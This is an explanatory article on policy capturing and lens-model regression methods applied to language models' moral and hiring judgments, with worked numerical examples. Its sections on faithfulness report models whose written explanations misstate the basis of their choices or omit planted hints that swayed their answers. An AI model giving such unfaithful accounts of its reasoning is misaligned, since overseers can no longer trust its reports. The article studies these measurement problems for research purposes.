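# Policy capturing of language models' moral judgments with lens model methods

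## What are policy capturing and the lens model, and what would it mean for them to reveal a policy?

Policy capturing is a statistical method for describing how a judge weighs information. A researcher gives the judge many cases, records a verdict on each, and fits an equation that reproduces the verdicts from features of the cases. The judge may be a doctor, a loan officer, a court or, in recent work, a language model. The features are called *cues*, the verdict is the *judgment*, the rule the judge uses to get from cues to judgment is the judge's *policy*, and the fitted equation is the *captured policy*. Psychologists have long asked whether the captured policy is also the judge's own policy or only a formula that gives the same answers, and the question matters again now that researchers fit such equations to the moral judgments of language models.

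### The lens model

The method grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist who studied perception in Vienna and later at Berkeley. Brunswik held that people rarely have direct access to what they want to know, and infer it from cues that are only partly reliable. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who judges tomorrow's weather from today's temperature, rainfall and other readings, each of which goes with tomorrow's weather often but not always. Brunswik drew this as a lens, with the hidden quantity on the left, the forecaster's judgment on the right, and the cues in the middle as the glass the forecaster looks through. The lens image came from his colleague Fritz Heider, but Brunswik was the one who cared about experiments and measurement.

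The left half of the lens describes how closely a cue, such as today's rainfall, is related to what happens in the world, such as tomorrow's weather. Brunswikians call this the cue's ecological validity. The right half describes how closely the cue is related to the judge's forecast, which is called cue utilization. Utilization can differ greatly from validity, since a forecaster may rely on a worthless cue or ignore a good one. The correlation between forecasts and actual weather measures accuracy. The scheme is complicated by the fact that cues tend to be correlated with each other (rainy days are often cool) and that judges are inconsistent and may make different forecasts from the same readings on different days.

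### From the lens to an equation

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, extended the lens model from perception research to clinical judgment in 1955. In his study, described in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The clinicians' judgments had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on an ordinary IQ test, which served as the right answers. Hammond then fitted a separate equation to each clinician's judgments, using four Rorschach scores as cues. Equations fitted to the judgments of 39 patients predicted the clinicians' judgments of the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85.

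Such an equation is usually a weighted sum. Suppose a judge rates how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, and that there are two cues, the severity of the harm and the degree to which the actor meant it, also on scales from 0 to 10. The captured policy might be:

wrongness = 1 + 0.6 × harm + 0.3 × intent

For an act with harm 5 and intent 8, the equation gives 1 + 3 + 2.4 = 6.4. If the judge said 7, the equation is off by 0.6. *Regression* finds the starting value (here 1) and the *weights* (0.6 and 0.3) that make the squared errors, summed over all cases, as small as possible. Weights depend on the units of the cues, so researchers normally put the cues on a common scale before comparing weights.

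The usual measure of fit is *R²*, the share of the variance in the judgments that the equation accounts for. If the squared distances of the judgments from the judge's average add up to 200, and the squared errors of the equation's predictions add up to 40, R² is 1 − 40/200, or 0.8. An equation that does no better than guessing the judge's average every time scores 0, and one that predicts every judgment exactly scores 1. A correlation of 0.85, as with Hammond's clinicians, corresponds to an R² of about 0.72. The unexplained variance may come from the judge's inconsistency, a cue that the researcher left out, or a way of combining cues that a sum cannot express, and R² alone cannot separate these.

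Hammond's 1955 paper also covered a study in which clinicians judged how patients responded to surgical anesthesia, with no objective outcome to compare their judgments against. Without an outcome, the researcher can't model the left half of the lens and can only describe how each judge uses the cues or compare one judge with another. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, splits a judge's accuracy into parts, but it requires both halves. The one-sided design became the most common version of the lens model, and it is what most people now mean by policy capturing. It also suits moral judgment, because there is no agreed set of right answers to moral questions.

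A later study of British bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton, which Dhami and Mumpower use as their worked example, has all the usual parts of a policy capturing study. The researchers mailed 81 judges 41 hypothetical cases each. Each case described a defendant using nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offense and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. The judges chose between bail, bail with conditions, and custody. The researchers used seven duplicate cases among the 41 to measure consistency and set aside seven others to test the captured policies. Afterwards the judges ranked the cues by importance, and the researchers compared these rankings with the equations.

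By the 1970s the method had spread widely. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists studies of business managers, loan officers, graduate admissions committees, trout hatchery employees and US senators. Linear equations predicted the senators' roll-call votes and accounted for most of the predictable variance in the judgments studied.

### A language model as the judge

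A language model is in some ways a much more convenient subject than a bail judge, because a researcher can give it thousands of cases without tiring it. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had ten language models decide 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, under three sets of instructions, and described each case with 45 yes-or-no cues. The 41 decisions of a single bail judge are too few for ordinary regression to estimate 45 separate weights.

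A language model also has no memory of its earlier answers when it starts a new conversation. A researcher can give it the same case fifty times, or change one detail and ask again, without the earlier verdict influencing the later one. Such comparisons are hard to make with a single human judge, because researchers have to mix duplicates in with the other cases and hope that the judge doesn't recognize them.

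In the bail study, the researchers wrote the cues into the descriptions, for example by calling community ties "strong" or "weak". A moral story in ordinary prose has no number for harm or fairness, so someone has to supply one, and the language model judging the story can do this too. Petrasch's *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments* presents an extended lens model in which human and machine judges rate persons, situations and the cues themselves. In Weller and Barkett's study, GPT-5.4-mini coded the cues for all 1,000 court cases and was also one of the ten judges, so its judgments were predicted from cues it had coded itself.

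The last difference is that researchers can record and replace a language model's internal states, whereas they can only infer a person's use of cues from the person's judgments (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Laubrock therefore splits the judge's half of the lens into two stages. The model first encodes the cues of a text in its internal states, then turns those states into an answer. In six openly available models and their further-trained versions, simple classifiers fitted to the internal states could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones quite well, but the models' own answers could not. So a model may encode a cue without using it properly in its judgment.

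### Three things a captured policy might show

A researcher with a well-fitting equation can be claiming any of three things.

- The *prediction claim* is that the equation predicts the judge's verdicts on new cases of the same kind.
- The *intervention claim* is that the equation predicts how a verdict changes when someone changes one cue and leaves the rest of the case alone.
- The *process claim* is that the judge computes its verdict in the way the equation describes, from those cues, with those weights, combined in that manner.

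These claims are easy to confuse. "One more point of harm adds 0.6 to the wrongness rating" is an intervention claim if it is about the judge, even though it sounds like it only restates the equation above.

A regression can predict a model's judgments perfectly from a cue the model does not use. Suppose a language model rates the wrongness of violent acts only by how much harm the attacker *intended*. The researcher, unaware of this, has rated the cases only for how much harm the attacker *caused*. The two amounts are equal in every case, so the regression gives wrongness = harm caused, with an R² of 1.

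| Case | Harm caused | Harm intended | Equation predicts | Judge answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shove leaves a bruise, as planned | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A beating breaks an arm, as planned | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The same shove, but the victim falls and dies | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| A poisoning fails because the powder was sugar | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The prediction claim is true of every attack that goes to plan, and observing another thousand such attacks would not change that. The intervention claim is false, because in the third row the harm rises from 2 to 10 and the judgment stays the same. The process claim is also false, because the judge's rule doesn't use harm caused.

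The intervention claim can also hold without the process claim. A judge could have a stored list of verdicts, one for each of the 121 combinations of harm and intent on two scales from 0 to 10, in which every entry happens to equal 1 + 0.6 × harm + 0.3 × intent. Changing either cue would then change the verdict as the equation predicts, even though the judge only looks up verdicts and never weighs or adds anything.

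Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show with arithmetic rather than moral judgments that two rules can predict the same answers but respond differently to an intervention. They trained small language models to do arithmetic in two written steps, with numbers that wrap around at 97. Given 2 × 9 − 19, the model should write 18 − 19 and then 96. It might get the 96 from the written middle step, or it might ignore that step and work directly from the original problem. Correctly worked examples can't distinguish these rules, because both give the same answer. Changing the 18 to a 30 can, because a model that uses the middle step then answers 11, while a model that skips it still answers 96. When the training data contained few errors, the models used the middle step. Once errors in the middle steps passed a certain rate, the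 models learned to skip those steps.

Hammond's own writings moved between claims about prediction and claims about process. In 1955 Hammond said only that it was possible to build "some probability model" of the clinicians, a cautious claim about prediction. Nine years later Hammond and two co-authors made a claim about process, writing that the clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure both in function and in content". They based this on the similarity between regression equations. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond retracted the claim in 1996 and admitted to having overemphasized regression, which the lens model does not require. Psychologists call a model *paramorphic* if it predicts judgments well without being known to match the process behind them.

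### The trouble with "faithful"

Language model researchers often ask whether an explanation or simplified description of a model is "faithful", and they use that word for all three claims.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, which is the sense closest to the process claim. But some of the tests they surveyed assessed prediction instead, by measuring how often a simpler model reproduced the original's decisions. Others assessed intervention, by deleting the words that an explanation marked as important and checking whether the decision changed.

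Later work still uses all of these senses. In research on circuits, which are small parts of a network that may carry out a particular task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a circuit as faithful if it reproduces the full model's behavior on the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because two quite different functions can give the same output for one input. This warning also applies to captured policies. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses the intervention sense, in which a model's explanations are faithful if they often cite the concepts that have large causal effects on its answers and seldom cite those with negligible effects.

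Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the prediction sense, in which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They asked other language models to make such predictions with and without the explanation, for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, and found that the explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the wrong predictions. The cases in each pair differ in at most two features, which makes the test somewhat closer to an intervention. One pair was a moral dilemma about a self-driving car. GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women exchanged, it swerved, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue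 straight.

The choice of meaning changes the results, sometimes greatly. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to match a planted hint, and scored whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On the same cases, three scoring methods gave acknowledgement rates of 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 percent. The widest gap was for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, at 97 percent under one method and 54 under another. The lenient method mostly counted a mention of the hint as acknowledgement, while the strict one required the reasoning to use the hint as a reason for the answer. One model ranked first of twelve under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one.

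Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that better measurement will not settle this, because the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation is supposed to claim. They analyze eight published criteria, all of which compare a model's output on one input with its output on altered inputs, and show that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Take a story in which a man plans a cruel act for weeks and laughs while he does it, and an explanation of the verdict "very wrong" that cites only the planning. Suppose the planning alone would have produced the verdict, and so would the laughter alone. The explanation then does well on one reasonable test, whether the cited feature suffices for the verdict, but fails another, whether the verdict depends on that feature, because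 the verdict would be the same without the planning.

Policy capturing has inherited this ambiguity. Weller and Barkett call a model faithful when it adopts an organization's policy rather than merely copying its decisions, a definition that concerns the decision process. However, they compare weights fitted to observed decisions, which they reasonably describe as a proxy for that process. How good a proxy the weights are depends on which of the three claims the evidence supports.

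## How is a language model's moral policy captured, step by step?

Researchers can use much the same procedure for a language model as for human judges to find out, for example, how it weighs harm against intent when it rates the wrongness of an act. They choose cues, assemble cases, score each case on every cue, collect judgments, fit an equation and test it on new cases. The details differ, mainly because small changes in the prompt can change a language model's answers.

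### Choosing the cues and the cases

A cue has to vary across the cases, because a regression cannot estimate a weight for intent if every story is about deliberate harm. The researcher also has to decide how much interpretation a cue may require. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people evaluate AI responses, separates the observable cues in a text from the attributes that a reader perceives in it. For example, readers can observe that a driver drank four beers, but they may rate the driver's recklessness differently.

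Researchers can write the cases themselves or collect real ones. For example, they might write 25 short stories about a neighbor who damages someone's car. Harm ranges from 1 (a scratch) to 5 (a wrecked car), and intent ranges from 1 (an accident) to 5 (an act planned for weeks). Each combination appears once. This *full factorial* design keeps harm and intent uncorrelated, which makes their weights much easier to separate than with most sets of real cases.

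However, written cases can be tidier than the cases a judge ordinarily sees. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged 60 résumés or the corresponding profiles. When they judged profiles, the cues explained more of the variance in their judgments, and they used the cues differently. A researcher who uses only tidy cases may therefore get a better fit and different weights than the judge's ordinary work would give.

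By contrast, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Real posts contain cues that nobody planned, such as the narrator's attempts at self-justification, and researchers have to find and code these cues before fitting an equation.

### Getting a number for each cue

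Every case needs a *cue rating*, a number for how much of the cue it contains. In the car stories, these ratings come from the design, so a story the researcher wrote to have harm 4 gets a harm rating of 4. No coder has to rate the stories, but the model may understand a story differently from the person who wrote it.

Another rater can code cases that already exist, as GPT-5.4-mini did for Weller and Barkett's court cases. Even random coding mistakes distort the estimated weights. Suppose a judge gives harm a weight of 6 and intent a weight of 4. The coder rates intent perfectly but makes random errors on harm with a standard deviation of one point. Across the 25 stories, the true harm ratings have a variance of 2, and the errors add a variance of 1. Regression then estimates the weight of harm as 4, two thirds of its true value, so the judge appears to weigh harm and intent equally.

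The judge can also rate the cues itself. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, with each person described by one act. Each model made about 1,700 such choices. The researchers used each model's choices to score 229 acts with the Elo method, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They then had the same models compare people described by two acts, and checked how well each model's own act scores predicted its choices. Using the model's own scores removes any mismatch between how a coder and the judge understand an act. However, an overall impression of a case may influence both a model's cue ratings and its verdict, which would inflate the fit.

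### Collecting the judgments

Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) collected ratings carefully in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*. They had two models rate the wrongness of ten acts, such as killing, cheating and breaking a promise, from 0 to 100. Each conversation contained only one act, so the models could not rate it by comparison with the others. They repeated each condition 30 times, for 12,000 conversations in all.

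The models gave a plain number in all but 102 conversations, refusing to answer in 58 and hedging in 44. The refusals and hedges clustered on the more contestable acts. The ratings that the researchers could recover from hedged answers were lower than the others, so dropping them would have made the models look slightly harsher on those acts.

In the same experiment, the simulated user talked about work in one of twenty professions before asking for a rating, without expressing any moral opinion. GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36 points between the profession with the most permissive ratings and the one with the harshest. A captured policy therefore describes a model's judgments under a particular prompt, and a researcher has to keep that prompt fixed.

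When the judgment is a choice between two options, the researcher should present the options in both orders. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, using six sets of stories that differed in severity. For each set, they tested whether the choices formed a consistent ranking of seven moral principles. Swapping the order changed the result in 26 of 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation under one order and the second least bad under the other.

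Averaging the two orders cancels a simple preference for the first option, but it can create a policy the model never showed. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all orders and sets, the rankings for four of the five models were neat and similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. It is safer to fit each order separately first, and average only if the results agree.

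Researchers repeat cases to find out how consistent the judge is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every unaltered post three times and found that models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same post in 4 to 13 percent of cases. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within that range. Changing the format of the request had a much larger effect. Verdicts matched in only 67.6 percent of cases across structured prompts that differed in where the instructions were placed or in whether the verdict came before the explanation. A model can therefore be fairly consistent under one format and still judge differently under another, which repeating a single prompt would not reveal.

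Wasson and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. One run gives as much information as many sampled answers. However, this method measures the answer before the model has written any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

### Fitting the equation

Suppose the model rates the 25 car stories by the rule

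wrongness = 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent

and the researcher, who doesn't know the rule, sees only the ratings.

| | Intent 1 | Intent 2 | Intent 3 | Intent 4 | Intent 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 1 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 28 |
| Harm 2 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 34 |
| Harm 3 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 40 |
| Harm 4 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 46 |
| Harm 5 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 52 |
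| Average | 32 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 40 |

In a balanced design like this one, ordinary regression (*least squares*) finds the weights by comparing averages. The row averages rise in steps of 6 and the column averages in steps of 4, so the fitted weights are 6 and 4. The equation must give 40 for the middle story, so the starting value is 40 − 18 − 12 = 10. The fitted equation has an R² of 1.

Harm accounts for 69 percent of the variance and intent for 31 percent, even though their weights are 60 to 40, because variance depends on the squares of the weights, and 6² to 4² is 36 to 16. In the table, the squared distances of the 25 ratings from their average of 40 add up to 2,600. Replacing every rating with its row average removes the effect of intent and leaves 1,800, or 69 percent of the total. Using column averages instead removes the effect of harm and leaves 800, or 31 percent.

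These shares depend on the cases as well as the judge. If the researcher keeps only the 15 stories with harm between 2 and 4, harm's share falls to 43 percent, while the weights stay at 6 and 4. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues that the raw weight is the best measure of importance because it gives the expected change in the rating for each added point of a cue. That is a good reason to report raw weights, but they aren't enough to determine which cue matters more, because harm and intent are measured in different units.

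A real model's ratings would also vary from run to run. If they scatter around the rule with a standard deviation of 5 points, they add a variance of 25 to the rule's own variance of 104 (2,600 divided by 25). Even the true rule would then have an R² of only about 0.81. Averaging five ratings per story cuts the added variance to 5 and raises R² to about 0.95. Without repeated ratings, the researcher couldn't tell whether an R² of 0.81 came from inconsistent ratings or a missing cue.

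Researchers analyze choices with *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted cues to predict the odds of an answer. Each cue's weight is constant, but its effect on the probability depends on how likely the answer already is. Suppose a model must pick the worse of two acts, and each extra point of harm in one act adds 0.6 to the logarithm of the odds of picking it. If the acts are otherwise evenly matched, one extra point raises the probability from 50 to 65 percent. If the model would already pick that act 95 percent of the time, the same point raises the probability only to 97 percent.

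Language models often give the same answer every time, which causes a problem for ordinary logistic regression. If the cues separate the two answers perfectly, the regression has no finite solution, because larger weights always fit slightly better. Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which keeps the weights finite by penalizing large ones.

### Trying the equation on new cases

An equation with many cues can fit chance patterns in a sample, so researchers test it on cases they held back, as Hammond did with half of the patients. In *cross-validation*, they rotate the held-back group so that every case is used for testing. Laubrock did this with an equation that predicted whether a person or a machine had written each of 300 short chat messages. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with actual authorship on the messages used for fitting and 0.40 in cross-validation, so the share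 of variance explained fell by about half.

For yes-or-no judgments, the percentage of correct predictions can be misleading. Weller and Barkett also had five models classify loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks, and DeepSeek-v3.2 approved only 5.5 percent of them. An equation that always answered "bad" would match DeepSeek 94.5 percent of the time. Weller and Barkett instead reported the probability that the equation scores a randomly chosen applicant the model approved above a randomly chosen one it rejected. This probability is 0.5 for guessing, and in five-fold cross-validation it was between 0.91 and 0.94 for all five models.

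Researchers can also test the procedure on an artificial judge whose rule they know. Zhang and colleagues built one that always added up the scores of a person's acts, and ran it through both rounds of comparisons. A perfect procedure would have recovered a slope of 1, and theirs recovered 0.973 on average. They used the shortfall to correct the slopes of the real models. More studies should include this check, because it takes little work and helps researchers avoid attributing the method's distortion to the model.

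### Gemini as a recruiter

The clearest large example is about hiring, which isn't a moral judgment in the narrow sense but does involve fairness. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the freelance marketplace Malt was already using. They created 10,800 freelancer profiles by combining attributes such as experience, skills, daily rate, client ratings, education and a first name that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, for a total of 172,800 cases. Gemini rated the chance of hiring from 0 to 10 three times per case, and the three ratings differed in only 2.48 percent of cases.

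The researchers averaged the three ratings and fitted a linear equation by least squares. Each weight measured the change in rating from a reference candidate, a European man who matched the project on every point. Too little experience lowered the rating by 2.25 points, no reputation on the platform by 1.2, and a poor match in skills by 0.7. A bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by 0.06, and the names made almost no difference on average.

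Hoffmann and colleagues gave each daily rate its own weight. Gemini rated freelancers 0.3 to 0.6 points lower for charging either more or less than the client offered. A single slope for price would have largely hidden both penalties, because they push the slope in opposite directions.

The equation explained 90 percent of the variance, and the researchers concluded that Gemini behaves "as if it applies a weighted sum of profile attributes". A random forest, which can also pick up interactions between attributes, explained 93 percent on the data used to fit it. Gemini's ratings hardly changed between runs, so inconsistency can't explain much of the remaining 10 percent. Some of it probably comes from interactions, and some from differences between projects.

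Because the attributes varied independently, the weights support claims about how changing an attribute would change Gemini's rating, at least on average and for this prompt. We can say only that Gemini rated candidates as if it used these weights, because the experiment did not examine how it arrived at its ratings. The weights also changed when Gemini ranked three candidates side by side instead of rating them individually. Skills became by far the most important attribute, and names and education counted for more.

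### Average effects in the Moral Machine

Much of the work on language models' moral choices reports average effects instead of a full equation. It builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, on text versions of these dilemmas. A program generated 10,000 dilemmas by varying nine factors: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Models that reason at length judged only the first 5,000 because they are slower.

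*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) set out the method and includes the following dilemma. If a car continues, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. The model has to choose one of the two cases, and Takemoto discarded answers that did not. Llama 2 gave a clear choice in about 80 percent of dilemmas, but a larger version of it almost never did.

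The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, measures the influence of each factor. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability of choosing an option when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all the combinations in which the others occur. In randomly generated dilemmas, it's the difference between two rates. If a model spares 70 percent of the young groups and 30 percent of the old ones, the AMCE of youth is 0.4. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic effect, as Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*.

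Random generation justifies this calculation. *MoCa* (2023) instead estimated AMCEs from stories in published experiments, arguing that papers testing different theories would mix the factors more or less at random. It acknowledged that its selection of stories might have introduced a bias.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models with human respondents. GPT-4 favored the same side as people on most factors, but more strongly.

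| Preference for sparing | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | above 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More characters over fewer | above 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | −0.1 | 0.2 |

In the 2026 study, Takemoto treated each model's nine AMCEs as a point in space and measured its distance from the human point. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a distance about 21 percent shorter. But a model's preferences can change abruptly between versions or with the prompt. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers, with an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians, and a later version had an AMCE of 0.7. Kim and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to answer as a progressive person reversed its preference for saving people of high social status.

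### Why an average effect is not a weight

In the car stories, one more point of harm adds 6 to the rating whatever the intent, so the average effect of a point of harm is also 6. When a factor's effect depends on the other factors, its effect in a particular story can differ from its average effect.

A model might always save the larger group, and save the younger group when the two are equal in size. If half of the dilemmas have equal groups, the AMCE of youth is 0.5. If a tenth do, it is 0.1. The model's policy is the same in both experiments, and the AMCE changes because the researcher changed the mix of dilemmas.

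GPT-4's two highest AMCEs, for saving people over pets and for saving the larger group, can both exceed 0.9 only because the dilemmas rarely force a choice between the two preferences. If half of the dilemmas had set a few people against a larger number of pets, GPT-4 would have had to give up one preference to satisfy the other, and the two AMCEs could not have added up to more than 1. GPT-4's actual AMCEs therefore don't show whether it would save one person or five dogs.

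An AMCE of zero doesn't show that a model ignores a factor. A model might spare pedestrians who cross legally and spare the passengers whenever the pedestrians cross illegally. If both situations are equally common, the AMCE for pedestrians over passengers is zero, although the model distinguishes between the two groups in every decision. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that averages can hide such interactions and that a precise estimate near zero shows only a weak average effect.

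*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that AMCEs also don't give rates of exchange. In the car stories, two points of harm are worth three points of intent, because both add 12 to the rating. No such rate can be calculated from GPT-4's AMCEs of 0.6 for lawfulness and 0.4 for gender.

An average effect can also come from misreading the cases. In Takemoto's 2023 study, PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group. When prompted to explain such choices, it often gave the false reason that fewer people would die. If these explanations reflect how it chose, PaLM 2 was applying a rule of saving more people but miscounting them, and its negative AMCE for group size measured that error.

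## Why does a close fit not show how a judge decides?

An equation can closely reproduce a judge's verdicts even if the judge reaches them by a different process. Hoffman (1960) made this argument in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, five years after Hammond's Rorschach study, and introduced the word *paramorphic* for such equations.

### One formula, two minerals

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate (CaCO₃), but their atoms are arranged differently, so they differ in hardness and optical properties. Aragonite can slowly turn into calcite, and mineralogists call the resulting crystal a paramorph because its structure has changed but its composition has not. Hoffman compared a captured policy to a chemical formula, which is accurate and useful for prediction but does not specify the crystal's inner structure.

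Hoffman added an algebraic example in which the equation √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts a judge's ratings from two cues, X and Y. The expression under the root is the square of X + Y, so for positive cues the equation always gives the same answer as adding them. With harm 3 and intent 4, it gives the square root of 9 + 16 + 24, which is 7. Yet the equation seems to describe a judge who squares each cue and also considers them in combination. Because the two equations always give the same answer, neither testing more cases nor changing a cue could show which one describes how the judge decides. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not mean that the researcher had "discovered" the mental process.

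If every case has the same two cues, regression fits a judge who adds them and a judge who averages them equally well, because the average is always half the sum. The two rules give different judgments when a cue is missing. Suppose a judge first learns only that an act's harm is rated 8, and then learns that the actor's intent is rated 4. A judge who adds moves from 8 up to 12, while a judge who averages moves down to 6. Birnbaum (1976) noted that early researchers had concluded that people's predictions were additive because the correlations with an additive equation seemed large, but Birnbaum's own data were consistent with averaging.

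This did not trouble Hoffman, who wrote that a mathematical model need not resemble any "actual" state of affairs inside the judge. That position is reasonable if the goal is only to predict judgments. But in the same paper Hoffman also interpreted the weights, with some reservations, as the importance the judge attaches to each cue, which is a claim about the judge. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), later used "paramorphic" in a stronger sense, to mean that judges do not compute a weighted average but can be simulated by one. Hoffman had claimed only that nobody knew how accurately the equation represented the process.

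### Hoffman's judges

Two judges in Hoffman's examples, numbered 15 and 18, each estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. Weighted sums of this information correlated .948 with Judge 15's estimates and .829 with Judge 18's. To measure the judges' inconsistency, Hoffman had them rate the same people again several days later. The correlation between the two rounds, which psychologists call reliability, was .876 for Judge 15 and .836 for Judge 18.

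The square root of the reliability estimates the highest correlation that any equation could reach with a single round of ratings. For Judge 18 this ceiling is .914. Dividing .829 by .914 gives .907, the correlation *corrected for attenuation*. Its square is .823, so the weighted sum accounts for about 82 percent of the consistent variance in Judge 18's estimates. For Judge 15 the ceiling is .936, and the same division gives slightly more than 1, which Hoffman reported as "1.00+". A true correlation can't exceed 1, but this figure can because it is the ratio of two estimates, each with some error. Hoffman judged the linear equation quite sufficient for Judge 15 and less appropriate for Judge 18.

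The correction can't show what the equation missed for Judge 18, and Hoffman's own objection about calcium carbonate still applies to the near-perfect result for Judge 15.

Another of Hoffman's examples was a counselling psychologist, called Psychologist D, who rated how sociable people were from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. D described looking for an overall pattern. For a high rating, two or three of the scores for exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality had to be well above average, and the score for abasement had to be average or low. D considered the other four scores in pairs. For example, the desire for change and the desire for affiliation counted only if both were quite high or both quite low.

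Hoffman turned this description into an equation that multiplied the scores within each pair, reduced the influence of scores near the average, and used regression to set the weights. Its predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings, while an ordinary weighted sum of the eight scores reached .91, so the pattern D described made the prediction slightly worse. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that generalizing from a single psychologist was perhaps reckless.

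A simpler explanation is that Hoffman's equation was a poor translation of what D said. Multiplying two scores is a rough way to express "both quite high or both quite low", and the equation also dropped the four paired scores as separate cues. D's ratings were close to a weighted sum, and this pattern equation was no improvement, but D may still have used a pattern that the equation didn't express.

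### A judge who multiplies harm by intent

The 25 stories about the damaged car, with harm and intent each running from 1 to 5, can show how well a sum imitates a different rule. Suppose the judge now multiplies the two cues:

wrongness = harm × intent

In the story with harm 4 and intent 5, the rating is 20. A researcher who doesn't know the rule fits a weighted sum. The average rating rises by 3 for each point of harm and by 3 for each point of intent, and the overall average is 9, so regression gives:

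wrongness = 3 × harm + 3 × intent − 9

The table shows the judge's ratings, with the equation's predictions in brackets.

| | Intent 1 | Intent 2 | Intent 3 | Intent 4 | Intent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 1 | 1 (−3) | 2 (0) | 3 (3) | 4 (6) | 5 (9) |
| Harm 2 | 2 (0) | 4 (3) | 6 (6) | 8 (9) | 10 (12) |
| Harm 3 | 3 (3) | 6 (6) | 9 (9) | 12 (12) | 15 (15) |
| Harm 4 | 4 (6) | 8 (9) | 12 (12) | 16 (15) | 20 (18) |
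| Harm 5 | 5 (9) | 10 (12) | 15 (15) | 20 (18) | 25 (21) |

The squared distances of the ratings from their average add up to 1,000, and the equation's squared errors add up to 100, so R² is 0.90. The equation for Gemini's hiring ratings has the same R². The corresponding correlation is .949, about the same as Hoffman found for Judge 15 before the correction. Testing the equation on held-back cases would not expose the problem, because it would fit new stories from the same grid about equally well.

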